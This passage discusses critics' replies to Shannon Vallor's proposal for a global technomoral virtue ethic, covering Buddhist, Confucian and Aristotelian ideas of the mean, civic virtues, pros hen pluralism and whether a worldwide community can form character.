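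The list does not name *li* or *xiao* either, although civility and care cover part of each. Huff adds that an Aristotelian might consider flexibility and perspective to be features of every virtue rather than separate virtues. He suggests adding discretion, which would help people judge what to share with which audience, and resolve, which would help them keep their moral bearings among people with very different views.

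### Is Buddhism an ornament?

In March 2017, Curzer, Emily McRae and Don Howard commented on the book at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association. McRae (2018), in *Finding a place for buddhism in the ethics of the future*, welcomes the inclusion of Buddhist ideas, which philosophers writing about virtue rarely consider. But she asks whether these ideas shape the book's argument or merely decorate an Aristotelian project. She also doubts that one can fairly compare a single Greek thinker with a tradition that spans continents and millennia.

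Vallor replies that modern Aristotelians are diverse too, and that many reject Aristotle's views on women, slavery and the natural function of human beings. She includes the Asian traditions partly because leaving them out would reinforce the false impression that the Greeks invented virtue ethics, which she admits her own early articles gave. She also argues that Confucians correct Aristotle's relative lack of interest in family life, and that Buddhists correct his neglect of suffering. Buddhism is also her best evidence that very different peoples have believed in moral self-cultivation.

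McRae questioned whether Buddhists have exemplars in the same sense as Aristotle and Confucius do, and Vallor agrees that they do not. In one story, the Buddha gives away his wife and children in a former life. Vallor does not think listeners are supposed to copy him, but such stories enlarge their sense of how far generosity could go. Similarly, most lay Buddhists will never become monks or nuns, but they can learn from the discipline and intentions of those who do.

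These replies answer the charge that Buddhism is merely ornamental in Vallor's framework. Without it, her account of attention and of concern for distant beings would be much weaker. But Buddhists are still contributing ideas to a framework that others designed. Vallor says her framework is "not itself a Buddhist ethic" and that its purposes are purely worldly. It therefore leaves out liberation from rebirth, which many Buddhists consider the whole point of training the mind. She thinks the Buddhist denial of a lasting self causes no difficulty, since people can improve their character without believing that it is permanent. She also admits that her European education limits her understanding of Buddhism.

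### Three doctrines of the mean

Curzer objected that Vallor treats three different ideas of moderation as one. Aristotle's mean lies between too much and too little of a feeling or action, as courage lies between rashness and cowardice. The Buddha's Middle Way avoids both sensual indulgence and harsh asceticism, because neither leads to liberation. The Confucian mean is closer to balance and harmony in one's feelings and conduct.

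Vallor concedes that Curzer's points are well founded. She answers that Aristotle used the mean as a rough guide and found it awkward for some virtues, since nobody can be too just. The other traditions have different rough guides, and she claims only that all of them are concerned with "appropriate measure" in moral life. In general, she looks for "conceptual resonances" rather than equivalences. Two concepts resonate if they are close enough for people to have a useful conversation about them. She compares this to speakers of different languages, who can communicate even though few of their words match exactly.

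The comparison with translation is fair, but it addresses incommensurability of meaning and does not help people who understand each other and still disagree. An Aristotelian who hears that the Buddha gave away his children, for example, will understand the story and conclude that he went much too far. "Appropriate measure" is also so thin that a Kantian or a utilitarian could accept it.

Curzer also denied that Aristotle had any idea of extending moral concern to more and more people. Vallor had tried to find this idea in his account of the best kind of friendship, but she calls her reading speculative. If it fails, she writes, "so much the worse for Aristotle". She began with what all three traditions share, but if one of them lacks something she considers necessary, she keeps it anyway and revises the tradition. Her final standard is what people now need in order to flourish together,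 and a follower of one of the three traditions could ask who decides what that is.

### Civic virtues and missing traditions

Howard asked why Vallor had chosen only three traditions. She replied that the book was a "proof of concept" and that she could have discussed others, including Islamic, Hindu and African ones, though some would be easier than others to bring into resonance with virtue ethics. Her proof of concept is limited because she, like the psychologists who found six virtues in eight literate traditions, chose cases in which agreement was relatively likely. Futter's doubts about turning *ubuntu* into a theory of right action suggest that a fourth or fifth tradition might have been harder to include.

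Howard's main proposal is that Vallor should pay more attention to civic virtues, the traits that communities of engineers, companies, regulators and customers need to function well. His example is "Socratism", the habit of regularly asking what a community is trying to do and why. Vallor enthusiastically accepts the proposal and suggests adding mediation, the skill of helping other people resolve conflicts that seem hopeless. She also agrees that virtuous individuals alone cannot maintain worldwide systems of finance, transport and food production.

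Vallor is less sure whether an organisation can have a virtue. A company may act bravely for years, but in most traditions courage also requires appropriate feelings and motives, and it is unclear whether a company has any. This matters because she based her case for a global ethic on collective problems. If only individuals can be virtuous, her ethic affects governments and companies only through the people inside them, who may have little power to change what their institutions do.

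Williams objects that Vallor says little about people who profit from the present arrangements and would resist a more thoughtful use of technology. To persuade these people, Williams argues, philosophers would need much more power than they have.

### A pluralism with limits

In her reply, Vallor states that "conceptions of virtue and human flourishing are never universal". She doubts that even a single culture has one best way to live. She therefore accepts the objection's second premise and much of its third, but thinks a global ethic does not need agreement on content. According to Williams, her proposal also does not need everyone to join, only enough people to make a difference.

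She adopts Ess's "pros hen" pluralism to explain how one ethic can accommodate such variety. The Greek phrase means "towards one" and comes from Aristotle, who noticed that we call things healthy for different reasons. An apple is healthy because it helps produce health, and a good appetite because it is a sign of health. The two meanings differ, but both refer to health. Ess thinks that people in different cultures can relate to a shared norm in the same way. For example, Germans and Americans protect privacy mainly as an individual's right, while people in China and Thailand have protected mainly the privacy of the family or group. Ess treats these as two interpretations of one norm.

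Ess relies on practical wisdom, which can correct its own mistakes, to judge whether two practices really are interpretations of one norm. But people develop practical wisdom by learning from the exemplars of a particular tradition. If a father reads his daughter's letters, a liberal may see a violation of privacy where a traditional Confucian sees a family managing its own affairs. Each may think the other's judgement needs training, so the lack of a neutral standard remains a problem.

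The Confucian scholar Pak-Hang Wong objects that this pluralism could excuse clear evils and cannot resolve conflicts. Ess grants that it is only one tool among several and that people must sometimes take a stand. He himself starts from Kant's idea of human freedom.

In a passage quoted in Adrian Hon's review *Technology and the Virtues* (2018), Vallor proposes to tolerate differences between cultures unless they prevent people from taking part in solving the world's shared problems. By this test, any idea of "feminine virtue" that excludes women from education or public life is "globally intolerable". Vallor compares the arrangement to the Federation in *Star Trek*, whose members share civic virtues but keep their own customs.

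The test is less parochial than a demand that everyone adopt Aristotle's list of virtues, because any society that suffers from rising seas has its own reason to want competent partners. But it gives an odd reason for educating girls. Keeping a girl out of school is surely wrong mainly because it wrongs her, not because others lose her help with the climate. The test also does not settle what outsiders may do when a society fails it, and the charge of injustice is most serious on that question.

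### Exemplars and a shared vocabulary

Huff accepts that the world needs to deliberate together but thinks a single, concrete virtue ethic is out of reach for the foreseeable future. His argument depends on how people learn virtue.

1. People sustain a standard of virtue by recognising the same exemplars.
2. They can do this only in a moral community whose members trust one another to some degree.
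3. Industrial work, migration and new forms of communication have weakened the families and local communities in which such trust was common.
4. The exemplars of different traditions would find much to criticise in one another.
5. The world as a whole therefore lacks the shared exemplars that a concrete virtue ethic requires.

He adds that people have tried for centuries to build worldwide moral communities, such as Augustine's City of God, the Muslim *ummah*, the liberal "free world" and the Marxist workers' movement. None has united the world. A global ethic can also cause conflict when it clashes with local cultures, as Huff thought the elections and referendums of 2016 showed.

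Huff's argument is weakest where it assumes that exemplars and trust stay within communities. Martin Luther King, a Baptist minister, learned from Gandhi, a Hindu, and nominated the Vietnamese Buddhist monk Thich Nhat Hanh for the Nobel Peace Prize. But people often admire such figures selectively. A Christian can admire Gandhi's courage and non-violence without adopting his vow of celibacy or his views on diet. A distant hero also cannot notice, as a parent or teacher can, that a particular child has started telling convenient lies. Huff's conclusion about agreement on content therefore seems right, even if he underestimates how much exemplars can influence people outside their own communities.

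He thinks two smaller goals are achievable. A global subculture might share a virtue ethic, and people everywhere might share a vocabulary for discussing virtue. Vallor's framework suits the second goal because it is general and does not commit anyone to a particular tradition. A Confucian school and a Catholic one could both use her seven elements to examine how they teach, and then improve their practices in their own ways. They could also explain to each other what they mean by honesty, which would be useful because, as Vallor says, people have never been less certain what that virtue looks like.

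A shared vocabulary can still favour one side, as Ames complained about the word "virtue". But people can revise a vocabulary more easily than a creed, and can start using it before they agree about anything else.

### Can a worldwide community form character?

*Technology and the Virtues* (2018), an essay in Front Porch Republic, a magazine that favours local community, accepts most of Vallor's case for virtue but makes a more basic objection, that a worldwide, digitally connected community could not be close enough to form anyone's character. It argues that people become empathetic by sitting up at night with a sick child, not by leaving condolences on a web page. It adds that the Amish and the Bruderhof, two Christian groups that live in close communities, have a good record of deciding together which technologies to use because their members know one another and share an idea of the good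 life.

The essay quotes Vallor's answer that the alternatives are to give up hope, trust to luck or pray for rescue. This gives people a reason to try, but it doesn't suggest that they will succeed.

Vallor's more constructive argument uses MacIntyre's idea of a practice. She thinks that global practices are emerging with internal goods such as intercultural understanding, security and justice. People who pursue these goods together would need certain virtues, as chess players do, and would develop them by taking part. This may be true of some scientists and aid workers who spend years on a common project. But a diplomat who wants only the best deal for one country resembles MacIntyre's child who plays chess for candy. Most people never take part in such practices.

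The essay also points out that worldwide religions form character through local congregations. Mahāyāna Buddhism spread through East Asia in much this way, with monasteries and teachers in each country. Vallor can accept this, since she expects families, schools and communities to do much to form character, with support from global institutions. The ethic would then vary from place to place.

A reader of the essay asked whether problems as large as climate change need a response on the same scale. The author replied that global coordination depends first on forming people's character locally, but admitted that this was not a complete answer. A close community can raise honest and generous children who never think about the people downstream. King Xuan's kindness was limited in the same way. He spared the ox because he saw it but did nothing for the sheep, which he had not seen.
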